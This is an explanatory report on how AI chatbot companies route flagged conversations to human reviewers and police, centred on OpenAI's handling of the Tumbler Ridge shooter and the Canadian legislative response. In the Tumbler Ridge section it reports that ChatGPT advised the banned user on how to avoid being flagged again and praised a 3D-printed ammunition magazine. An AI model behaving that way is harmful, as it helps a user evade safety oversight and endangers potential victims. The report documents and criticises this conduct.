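# Human review of flagged AI conversations: reliability, privacy and the cost to reviewers

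## How a flagged conversation reaches a human reviewer

Companies that run chatbots have people review flagged conversations as a safety practice. Software scans what users write and flags messages that look dangerous or abusive. Employees or contractors then read some of those conversations and decide whether to dismiss the flag, close the account, alert a relative or call the police. No staff could read every conversation, since OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026).

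OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a post of 26 August 2025 about users in mental distress, briefly describes how the company handled the chats of users who were planning to harm others. It sent them to a small team that was trained on its usage policies and could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to another person, the company might report the user to the police. The company said it was not reporting people who threatened only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

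*People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, an article by Al-Sibai in the magazine Futurism, describes the outcry that followed the disclosure. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would work out a user's location for the emergency services. Another worry was swatters, who pose as someone else and make violent threats so that armed police raid that person's home. OpenAI had not replied when the article came out. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, was less sympathetic to the critics and thought closer monitoring was entirely predictable after the lawsuits and press campaigns over unwell users.

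On 28 April 2026, OpenAI published a fuller description in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which sets out the stages of the process. It is the company's own account and gives no figures for how many chats pass through each stage.

### One conversation, stage by stage

Daniel, an invented user, has lost his job at a warehouse. On Monday he asks ChatGPT to help him write a complaint about his former manager. On Wednesday night he writes that the manager "will get what's coming to him" and asks when night guards at warehouses usually change shift. On Thursday he asks how long police take to reach an industrial estate and says it is for a crime story.

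OpenAI lists its detection tools as classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and other monitoring systems, and it applies them to users' behaviour as well as their words. A classifier is a program that sorts content into categories. Microsoft (2026), in a transparency note on its Copilot assistant, describes using classifiers to detect harmful content in both users' messages and the system's responses. A classifier for violent threats would usually score each message and flag any that scored above a cut-off. Daniel's line about the manager might score fairly high, but his complaint letter would not, nor would a question about police response times on its own.

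A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. It can assess whether the conversations from all three evenings together form a plan. Hash-matching turns a file into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known illegal files, so it finds copies of known abuse images but not sentences Daniel has just written. A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, such as words or web addresses, and Daniel has used none of them. OpenAI does not explain which tool it uses for which task or where it sets the cut-offs.

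In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content that should have been blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. In its April post, the company acknowledged the harder problem that a message may look harmless on its own but form part of a worrying pattern across a long conversation or several conversations. Users can also report harmful content, but the title of a publication by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, casts doubt on how well this works: *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

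A flagged conversation joins a queue of cases waiting for a human reviewer. Companies usually order this queue by urgency. In an older, undated statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, wrote that it prioritises and queues cases for human review. OpenAI gives no waiting times, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up.

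One case at Anthropic shows how long the process can take. Brinsa (2026) recounts it in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, drawing on a local newspaper, the San Francisco Standard. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target. The company notified the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday morning. It is not public how much of that time the conversation spent in a queue and how much was spent reading it and deciding what to do.

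When the chat reaches the front of the queue, a first reviewer opens it. OpenAI says the reviewer looks at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, and works inside secure systems with limited access to user data. In Daniel's case, the reviewer would probably read Monday's complaint and Thursday's remark about a crime story, and might check whether he has asked for help with fiction before.

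The reviewer must decide whether Daniel has broken the rules and whether he may actually hurt someone. The answers can differ. A teenager who asks for a frightening message to send to a classmate as a prank has probably broken the rule against threats but may be no danger to anyone. Someone who never asks for anything forbidden may still alarm the reviewer. If the reviewer finds neither a violation nor a danger, they dismiss the case or move it down the list. OpenAI does not mention notifying the user when that happens.

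If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, the first reviewer escalates it, which means passing it to someone more specialised or senior for a deeper investigation. OpenAI escalates only a limited subset of cases and assesses the overall risk against structured criteria, which it does not publish. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. An investigator looking at Daniel's case would weigh the named grievance, the identifiable target and the two questions about security against the crime story and the absence of any weapon.

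If OpenAI finds that Daniel has committed what it calls a bannable offence, it closes his account, may ban any others he holds, and takes steps to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews the decision, though it does not say whether a different person does the review.

OpenAI may notify relatives under other conditions. If Daniel were sixteen, had linked his account to a parent's, and showed signs of acute distress, the parent might get a message with only the information needed to keep him safe. Parents cannot read the chats. In April OpenAI was preparing a similar arrangement for adults, who would name a trusted contact in advance. Since July 2026 it has told parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a summary of a later company post.

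The last possibility is a referral, in which the company itself decides to report a user to the police, rather than answering a police request for data. The stated threshold for referral changed between the two posts. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026 it wrote that it does notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It added that its criteria are flexible, because a user may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. A rule requiring all three would exclude Daniel, who has mentioned no weapon. The flexible standard leaves the decision to judgement, and two careful investigators could plausibly disagree about him. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but released no breakdown of the figure, as Rijo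 (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

### Why people take part, and how they can be wrong

OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". People who ask about violence in the news, vent anger at a relative, research a war or write a thriller use much of the same vocabulary as someone planning an attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI investigator described a similar problem in detecting political manipulation. An honest supporter and a covert government operator may both ask for a tweet backing the same candidate. The requests are nearly identical, and the deception lies in the fake account that later posts the tweet, so telling the two apart takes evidence from beyond the single request.

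A human reader has more of that evidence than a classifier that scores one message, but not much more. Everything OpenAI lists as material for the first review comes from the user's own activity on the service. Two Anthropic cases that Brinsa describes show the difficulty. The San Francisco man told the newspaper that he had been joking. In Florida, a woman told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. According to press accounts of her arrest report, automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them because they were so severe, and Anthropic reported them. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Either explanation could be false, but a reviewer with only the text would struggle to test them.

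Human reviewers also check the software. In its older statement, Anthropic wrote that it uses human reviews to audit its automated systems as well as to decide edge cases. A company that never read flagged chats would have little idea how often its classifiers were wrong.

A false positive is a harmless case treated as dangerous, which Daniel's would be if he is writing a crime story and loses his account or finds police at his door. A false negative is a dangerous case that is missed or dismissed. That would happen if he is planning to attack the manager but the classifier scores him too low, or the reviewer believes he is only writing a story. False negatives lower sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases that a system or reviewer catches. False positives lower precision, the share of flagged or referred cases that are actually dangerous.

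A made-up example shows how human review can raise precision but lower sensitivity. Suppose ten users are planning violence, and the software flags one conversation from each of 500 users, including eight of the ten. Its sensitivity is good, at eight in ten, but its precision is poor, at eight in 500. Reviewers read all 500 conversations and refer 20 people to the police, six of whom are planning violence. Precision rises to six in 20, because the reviewers rule out 478 harmless users. Sensitivity over the whole process falls to six in ten, because they also wrongly rule out two users who are planning violence.

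The software didn't flag the other two planners, so reviewers never saw their conversations. Human review can remove false alarms, but it can't recover what the software missed. To catch more of the ten, a company has to lower the cut-off for flagging and let strangers read more private conversations, most of them harmless because real attackers are so rare.

OpenAI's two descriptions give neither precision nor sensitivity. Precision would be easier to estimate, by following up the cases that reviewers refer. To estimate sensitivity, the company would have to know about dangerous users it never flagged, and it may learn of them only after an attack.

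### Where no person is involved

Much of the intervention that users notice is automated and involves no human reader. OpenAI explained in August 2025 that classifiers automatically block ChatGPT replies that conflict with the model's safety training. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and applies message by message. A change of model during an emotional chat therefore doesn't mean that an employee has opened it.

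Microsoft's Copilot also handles suicide risk automatically. When its classifiers detect language that suggests suicidal intent, Copilot breaks off the conversation and shows crisis resources such as a helpline number. Microsoft does not mention a human reviewer at that point.

OpenAI is extending automation to conversations about violence. On 30 October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously harming another person, according to Bot Mutiny. If this happens several times, the company may temporarily pause the user's account. It is unclear from Bot Mutiny's report whether a person confirms the pause.

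Companies keep their own staff from reading some business customers' conversations. Microsoft states in its documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot, that abuse monitoring runs in real time and that the service has opted out of the human review available in Azure OpenAI, a related Microsoft service. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* (August 2026) previewed a comparable system called Private Safety Processing, which would analyse a customer's content without giving OpenAI staff access to it, discard the data, and keep only narrowly defined signals of abuse. This design protects confidentiality, but it removes the contextual reading that OpenAI calls important for consumer chats, so a false alarm about a business user would presumably be harder to spot.

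### Safety review and quality review

People also read conversations that have not been flagged. Safety reviewers read chats that looked dangerous or abusive, while quality reviewers read and rate ordinary chats to improve a model's answers. Cox, working from leaked internal documents, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for quality review. They rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users, for example to make the chatbot less flattering, and may see whole conversations but not usernames. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, and Fortune (2025) called the practice common in the industry.

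Contractors who do quality review rate the chatbot's answers, for example by marking down a sycophantic one. Safety reviewers assess the user, and their judgment can lead to a ban. When a quality reviewer reads an ordinary chat about a divorce, the only justification for the intrusion is improving the product, since the user isn't suspected of anything. Companies therefore tend to let users opt out of quality review but not safety review.

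According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying answers to users' questions, turning off the "Keep activity" setting stops future chats from going to reviewers for product improvement, unless the user sends feedback. Google still uses those chats, "including with help from human reviewers", to protect itself, its users and the public. The same holds for temporary chats.

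In its privacy answers for Copilot, Microsoft says that some conversations undergo human review "for product improvement and digital safety purposes", without clearly separating the two. It says users cannot opt out of human review because investigators need it when they suspect a breach of the rules. Users can opt out of having their chats train the models, but people may still read those chats.

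### What the other companies publish

Anthropic (2026) names a Safeguards Team in its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its safety processes. The team designs the detection systems and enforces the usage policy. The company may warn, suspend or ban users who break the policy, and banned users can appeal. The hub includes counts of bans and appeals but no description of who reads flagged chats or what triggers a human review. Brinsa found that Anthropic's privacy policy refers to systems that flag conversations for safety review but does not mention human reviewers. The clearest evidence of a human review team in 2026 is therefore the arrest report from Florida.

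Google discloses more about who the reviewers are. They include trained staff of outside service providers, and Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to those providers. That helps privacy, but reviewers who cannot see the account cannot follow a pattern across a user's other chats, so cases like Daniel's would presumably need someone with fuller access. Google's explanation of human review does not list the stages of review or give a standard for calling the police.

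Microsoft does identify the trigger, a suspected violation of its code of conduct. It also discloses that outside research organisations help to review Copilot conversation logs, for instance to learn how people phrase requests for extremist material. The others do not mention such readers in these documents. Microsoft calls the readers who work on model quality "trained AI experts" but does not say who investigates suspected violations.

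The details Meta has published are about quality review. In a privacy notice for its AI assistant on Quest headsets, Meta says that vetted and trained personnel check stored voice recordings and transcripts to improve the product, with the pitch of the voices altered. The company also hires outside contractors to read chats and tune its models, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. Inshorts' *What does Meta's privacy policy say* quotes the policy on the review of AI conversations in general, which "may be automated or manual". The quoted line does not specify who would read a threat, or when.

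Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno tried to fill such gaps by asking the chatbots who sends a conversation to a human reviewer and who decides to involve the police. In a November 2026 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, which Brinsa summarises, they compared the models' answers with the documents of Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Baidu. One version of Claude answered that it did not know Anthropic's thresholds for review. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 answered that high-risk patterns go automatically to human moderators in real time. However, under the English-language terms for a preview of the ERNIE chatbot, the operator may screen users' content but has no duty to do so. A chatbot's description of its own oversight is generated text and a poor guide to what the company does.

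OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, on how it identifies, reviews and responds to potentially harmful content. Rijo noted that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

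## The Tumbler Ridge account: reviewed, banned and not reported to police

Far more detail is public about OpenAI's handling of one flagged account than the company gives in its general descriptions of its process. In June 2025 it reviewed and banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The company decided not to tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

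The evidence about that decision comes from unnamed insiders who spoke to reporters, a letter OpenAI sent to the Canadian government, lawsuits by victims and their families, and a journalist who has read many of the chats. These sources agree on the main events but differ on who wanted to call the police and who refused.

### From the first flag to the attack

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gives the fullest account of the June debate. According to people familiar with the matter, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged her posts, which alarmed employees, and about a dozen staff debated what to do. Some took the writing as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided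 against it.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed the outline of events in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that software detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and warranted a referral to police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025. O'Leary did not mention any disagreement among staff.

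After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI did not realise the banned user had come back.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). That makes eight victims, or nine deaths including the shooter. An early headline, still linked from The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), put the death toll at ten, but later lists of victims do not support that figure. At least 25 more people were injured.

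OpenAI told the Journal that it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the shooting. An RCMP spokesman confirmed this in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. The government of British Columbia said that OpenAI met its officials the day after the attack without mentioning the account, and waited until the day after the meeting to ask its provincial contact for help reaching the RCMP. The Post Millennial, a partisan news site, published the province's statement in *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooters ChatGPT history*. The OpenAI representatives at the meeting may not have known about the account, which other staff had closed eight months earlier.

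### The referral threshold, before and after

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the account had not met the company's criteria for a report to the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In ordinary usage, a threat is credible if there is good reason to think the person means it and could carry it out, and imminent if the violence may happen soon. Days of violent scenarios could greatly worry a reader and still not show an imminent risk if they included no date or sign of preparation.

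O'Leary described the June decision slightly differently, writing that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time. Planning is narrower than risk, and a reviewer who looks only for a plan will miss someone who is dangerous but has not told a chatbot about one. The two statements leave it unclear which test the staff applied.

OpenAI also told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. Similar concerns predated the attack. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025, two months after the ban, that it might report users to police, it faced an outcry over surveillance and the danger of sending armed police to the wrong home.

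According to O'Leary, OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not have spelled out the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI repeated these criteria in a public post in April 2026. O'Leary then admitted that, under the revised rules, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police if it discovered that account today. This admission has shaped much of the later argument.

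Both the letter and the post keep the words "imminent" and "credible", but what a reviewer may count as evidence of such a risk has changed. The absence of a stated plan appears to have weighed heavily against a referral under the old practice. A reviewer can now infer the danger from other signs, such as the length and intensity of someone's interest in violence.

O'Leary wrote 16 days after the shooting that OpenAI had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts on its criteria "several months ago", which would put the start of that work before the attack. If the looser criteria were also in use before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already closed. O'Leary did not mention doing so. Reviewing old cases would have taken some effort, but a case that a dozen employees had argued about would have been an obvious place to start.

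OpenAI's admission is hard to weigh because the company made it after everyone knew what the user had gone on to do, and that knowledge makes a referral look like the obvious choice. The criteria are unpublished, so outsiders cannot apply them to the June chats and see whether they reach the same answer. Nor can they tell how many harmless users would be reported to police under them.

### Where the process failed

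The early stages of the review worked. Software flagged the account, people read the chats, and the most serious question reached the company's leaders. OpenAI also recognised a breach of its rules and closed the account. More reviewers or a more sensitive classifier would have made no difference in June 2025, because the company already knew about the case.

This was a false negative at the last step. The account would have counted as a success in both a test of the classifier and a tally of correct bans. OpenAI could have discovered the mistake only by finding out what happened to people it had banned but not reported, which companies have little means of doing.

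The sources disagree about what the reviewers wanted. The Journal reported that "some employees" urged a report, which implies that others were unsure or opposed. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits allege that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that leaders vetoed it. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes the Journal's story in a way that suggests the dozen staff made the decision themselves.

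If the reviewers were split, the leaders had to settle a hard case, and the best remedy might be clearer criteria or an outside opinion. If the reviewers agreed on a referral, the leaders overruled the people who knew the case best. A company could guard against that by letting reviewers contact the police without the leaders' approval, or by requiring leaders to give written reasons when they refuse a referral.

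Some evidence suggests that the dispute went beyond one account. On 2 May 2026 the Journal published a further report on employees' warnings, which AI Law Wiki (2026) summarises. According to unnamed sources, employees had raised alarms inside OpenAI about failures to alert the police when users described plans for real-world violence. They doubted whether the company's policies and technical systems could identify and escalate imminent threats well enough. The summary does not give the number of cases, so it does not show how often OpenAI decided against a report its staff had wanted.

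### The second account

OpenAI already had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, including those banned for violent activity. O'Leary acknowledged that it did not catch Van Rootselaar. The company discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. It has not explained why it could not find the account sooner.

Services usually look for returning users by comparing new accounts with closed ones. A loose comparison locks out siblings and classmates who share a computer with a banned user, while a strict one misses some returning users. O'Leary promised better detection and said OpenAI would prioritize the highest-risk offenders. This makes sense because a company can tolerate more mistaken matches when looking for a few people banned over violence than when looking for everyone banned for spam.

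When a company bans a user without referring them to police, it also stops seeing what they write, and nobody else has been told to pay attention. If the person comes back unrecognised, they start with a clean record.

Little was publicly known about the contents of either account until 24 September 2026, when Mark Follman of the American magazine Mother Jones published an article about them. In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman says he reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoke to several people with knowledge of the matter. He described discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killings, and talk of becoming notorious. He said ChatGPT sometimes refused or pushed back, but also advised the user on how to avoid being flagged again. The last exchanges, on the day of the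 attack, were about school shootings.

Follman published a second article on 19 November. *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (Owen, 2026) summarised its main finding. In September 2025 Van Rootselaar uploaded a photograph of an ammunition magazine she had 3D-printed. ChatGPT praised it and later offered help with a fault. OpenAI had closed her first account three months earlier, so this exchange presumably took place on her second.

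Follman's sources are anonymous, and OpenAI declined to answer his questions, so the public has only his selection from the chats. He had asked whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account. Either the classifiers missed a user who was writing at length about mass killing, or they flagged the account and a human reviewer may have dismissed the case. That reviewer would have seen what looked like a new user, with no sign that a dozen colleagues had debated whether to report the same person.

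### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by telling the police about the chats. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, also said the company had the opportunity to prevent it (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

But the police already knew Van Rootselaar. The Journal reported that officers had gone to her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?* adds that she had spent time in hospital under the province's Mental Health Act and that the weapons used in the attack included an untraced firearm. A consumer technology site is a weak source for details of a criminal investigation, but if one of the weapons was untraced, removing the guns from her home again might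 not have stopped her from getting one.

A referral in June 2025 could have prevented the attack in February 2026 only if it reached officers who could connect it with her history. Those officers would then have had to act on it, perhaps by taking guns away or arranging treatment, and the effect would have had to last eight months.

A report sent the summer before the shooting might have taken some time to reach the right police officers. Two days after the shooting, OpenAI was still asking a provincial official to put it in touch with the RCMP, and it did not promise to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police until its letter of 26 February.

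Once a referral arrived, however, the history would have made it more valuable. A stranger's violent chats give officers little to go on, but police had already taken guns out of her home and would have had good reason to read hers closely. OpenAI did not know about the police visits, and the police had not seen the chats. The Journal described other warning signs, including posts about guns on social media and a game she had made on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting. A referral might have led someone to connect this information.

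Suppose, using invented figures, that a referral to police had a 90% chance of reaching the right officers, that they would then have had a 50% chance of taking effective action, and that this action had a 40% chance of still working eight months later. The chance of preventing the attack would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%. On those figures, a referral would probably not have prevented the shooting, but it would still have been well worth making in this case, because an 18% chance of saving eight lives far outweighs the burden of one more police visit to a home that officers already knew.

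Nobody can show that a report would have stopped Van Rootselaar, but the claim that it would have given the police a better chance of doing so is much easier to defend. The lawsuits and the politicians' statements tend to conflate the two claims.

### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who reads about the June chats now knows what happened later, so every violent line looks like a warning. The reviewers did not know this when they assessed the account, which was one of an unknown number in which people wrote about guns and killing. Most of those people presumably went on to hurt nobody.

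The published excerpts make this worse because they come from both accounts. The photograph of the magazine dates from September 2025 and the questions about school shootings from the day of the attack, so nobody at OpenAI could have seen either in June. The June decision can be judged fairly only on the June chats, and the public has seen only parts of those, through one journalist's reporting.

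Some employees wanted to call the police before the shooting, though, so the decision not to report the chats cannot be excused entirely as a mistake visible only in hindsight. Their warning deserves more weight than the opinion of someone who learned of the chats afterward.

Even so, it would help to know how often these employees were right about other users. If they had asked leaders to report five other users to police that year and two of those had turned out to be dangerous, their judgement would look excellent. If they had asked for reports in 500 cases and only this one had ended in violence, the leaders' reluctance would be easier to understand. OpenAI has not published how many accounts reached this stage in 2025 or what happened in those cases.

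### The lawsuits and OpenAI's reply

In April 2026, seven families and victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in California. The plaintiffs included the mother of a girl who died and a 12-year-old student who survived being shot. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed 30 more suits. This brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

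The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. They say its software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". O'Leary wrote that the company had found no credible and imminent planning. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because a classifier category called "attack planning" would also flag chats from novelists and people venting their anger. What the human reviewers concluded after reading the chats matters more than the software's label.

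The plaintiffs' most serious allegation is that OpenAI treated the risk of deaths as acceptable in order to protect its reputation. They say that its global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected the recommendation to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to him. He also called it "completely untrue" that the people who make these decisions do not prioritise safety. In the statements that The Straits Times quoted, Kwon did not say who had made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a report.

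OpenAI's internal documents could settle much of this, and the plaintiffs are demanding all those about the decision not to inform the police. Notes written in June 2025 would show what the reviewers thought before anyone knew the outcome, and could show whether the leaders discussed the threshold, the company's image or both. The claims about the veto and the motive remain allegations until a court has examined the evidence.

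In April, before most of the suits were filed, Altman apologised in a letter to a local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In September Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). By November his government was also suing the company for negligence.

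### Canadian proposals for a duty to report

In February 2026 British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a law setting a single national threshold at which AI companies would have to alert the authorities about a user. Federal ministers met OpenAI that month, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would step in if the company did not make changes quickly.

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-34, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026). The bill is milder than what British Columbia asked for. If a user expresses an intention to hurt others, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a service where they can talk to a person, but it would not have to call the police. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines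 on when companies should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

Those guidelines would cover content that may signal that someone will kill or seriously harm another person. The government's summary does not require the danger to be imminent, so such guidelines could have covered the June 2025 account, which did not meet OpenAI's own threshold. They would still depend on the companies' monitoring, because the bill does not require services to look proactively for all harmful content.

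The bill would also require each regulated chatbot service to submit a safety plan to the regulator with its criteria for passing chats to the RCMP, "if any exist", according to The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. The phrase suggests that a company could comply without having any criteria.

That article, an opinion piece critical of the bill, argues that companies will read the provision as encouragement to hand over sensitive conversations. The police might then obtain private messages for which they would otherwise need a judge's permission. This is a reasonable worry about guidelines, and a stronger one about a legal duty. A company that faced penalties for failing to report a dangerous user, but none for reporting a harmless one, would have a strong incentive to report whenever it was in doubt.

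Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the online safety bill in June but regretted that it did not require AI companies to report violent content to the police (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible, had told her that the government preferred guidelines. After the first Mother Jones article, she also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

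Sharma and Miller disagree over who should bear the risk of a wrong decision. Guidelines would leave the final judgement with the company, as it was in June 2025, though the company would answer to a public standard. A duty would make it harder for leaders to overrule worried reviewers, but it would also lead to more police visits to people who meant no harm.

The bill went to the House of Commons heritage committee in the autumn. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that the committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November. Miller cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). On 5 December the bill was still awaiting amendments, and it did not contain the reporting requirement British Columbia had requested.

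## Police referrals in 2026 and why rare threats produce false alarms

Judging how often reviewers' worries about violent users are justified would require knowing how many cases OpenAI reports to the police and what the police found in each. OpenAI has published the number of cases for only one quarter and has not published the findings.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI wrote in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, posted on 30 October 2026, that it "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" (July to September). That is a little over two a day, or roughly one for every 4.5 million ChatGPT users. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, attributed the number to the company, and Bot Mutiny pointed out that outsiders cannot check it.

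OpenAI added that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo lists the information missing from the post that a reader would need to judge that claim. OpenAI did not disclose which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned threats against particular people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It also gave no total for any earlier quarter and did not say how many conversations the 200 came from.

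If reviewers read 500 flagged conversations to make 200 referrals, they reported two in five users, but if they read 500,000, they reported one in 2,500. Figures for earlier quarters would show whether the looser criteria that OpenAI described to the Canadian government in February have led to more reports. Working out how many of the reported users were dangerous would require data on the outcomes of the referrals.

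As support, OpenAI linked to two news stories, one about a farmer in Brazil and one about a stalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Police arrested the Florida man in May and the farmer in June, before the quarter began, so neither can be among the 200. Even two cases from that quarter would be weak evidence about the rest, because a company picking examples will naturally choose ones that ended in an arrest.

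OpenAI publishes more about the requests it receives from police than about its own referrals to them. In the second half of 2025, governments sent it ten emergency requests for user data, and it reported disclosing data in response to one. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. The 2025 report gives separate counts of requests received, requests granted and accounts affected. A similar table for referrals could show how many cases OpenAI reported and in how many of them police found a danger.

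Outcomes would be harder to collect, because OpenAI has to learn them from someone else. Police do not routinely tell the source of a tip how the inquiry ended, and the company may often hear of an arrest from the news. Its planned safety report, which will cover July to December 2026, could fill some of these gaps.

### Darren Zhou

The man in the South Palm Beach case is evidently Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst. The most detailed timeline is in IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting. In March 2026, Zhou began telling ChatGPT about his break-up with a woman he had dated for six months. He described her hobbies, the places she went, his jealousy of other men and how he hoped to win her back. Investigators said the messages soon turned into threats to rape and murder her and then kill himself.

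Zhou wrote, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month," according to Berrien in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. He also talked of waiting in the car park of a sports centre and shooting her if she rejected him, according to 박 (2026) in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. He claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns.

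Zhou had supplied a target, a means and a date, so his case was much easier than one in which a user hints at violence. OpenAI detected the conversation, reviewed it and reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to the authorities in Florida. The company decided to report him, although Berrien's headline and that of Colton (2026), *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, credit the chatbot.

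In May, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office two months of Zhou's messages. By then he was also threatening the woman's family. If "this month" meant March, as 박's account implies, his deadline had passed at least a month earlier. The date OpenAI contacted the FBI is unclear, so either organisation could have caused the delay. Since the messages cover about two months, Zhou evidently kept using ChatGPT for weeks after the break-up. The software or the reviewers may have reacted late, or OpenAI may have reported him and left the account open.

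A deputy who read the messages concluded that they showed repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Officers then visited the woman to check that she was safe. She told them that Zhou was jealous and controlling, and that she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction. He had since pursued her through calls, texts and social media, and used apps to generate new phone numbers. She had kept screenshots of many harassing and threatening messages.

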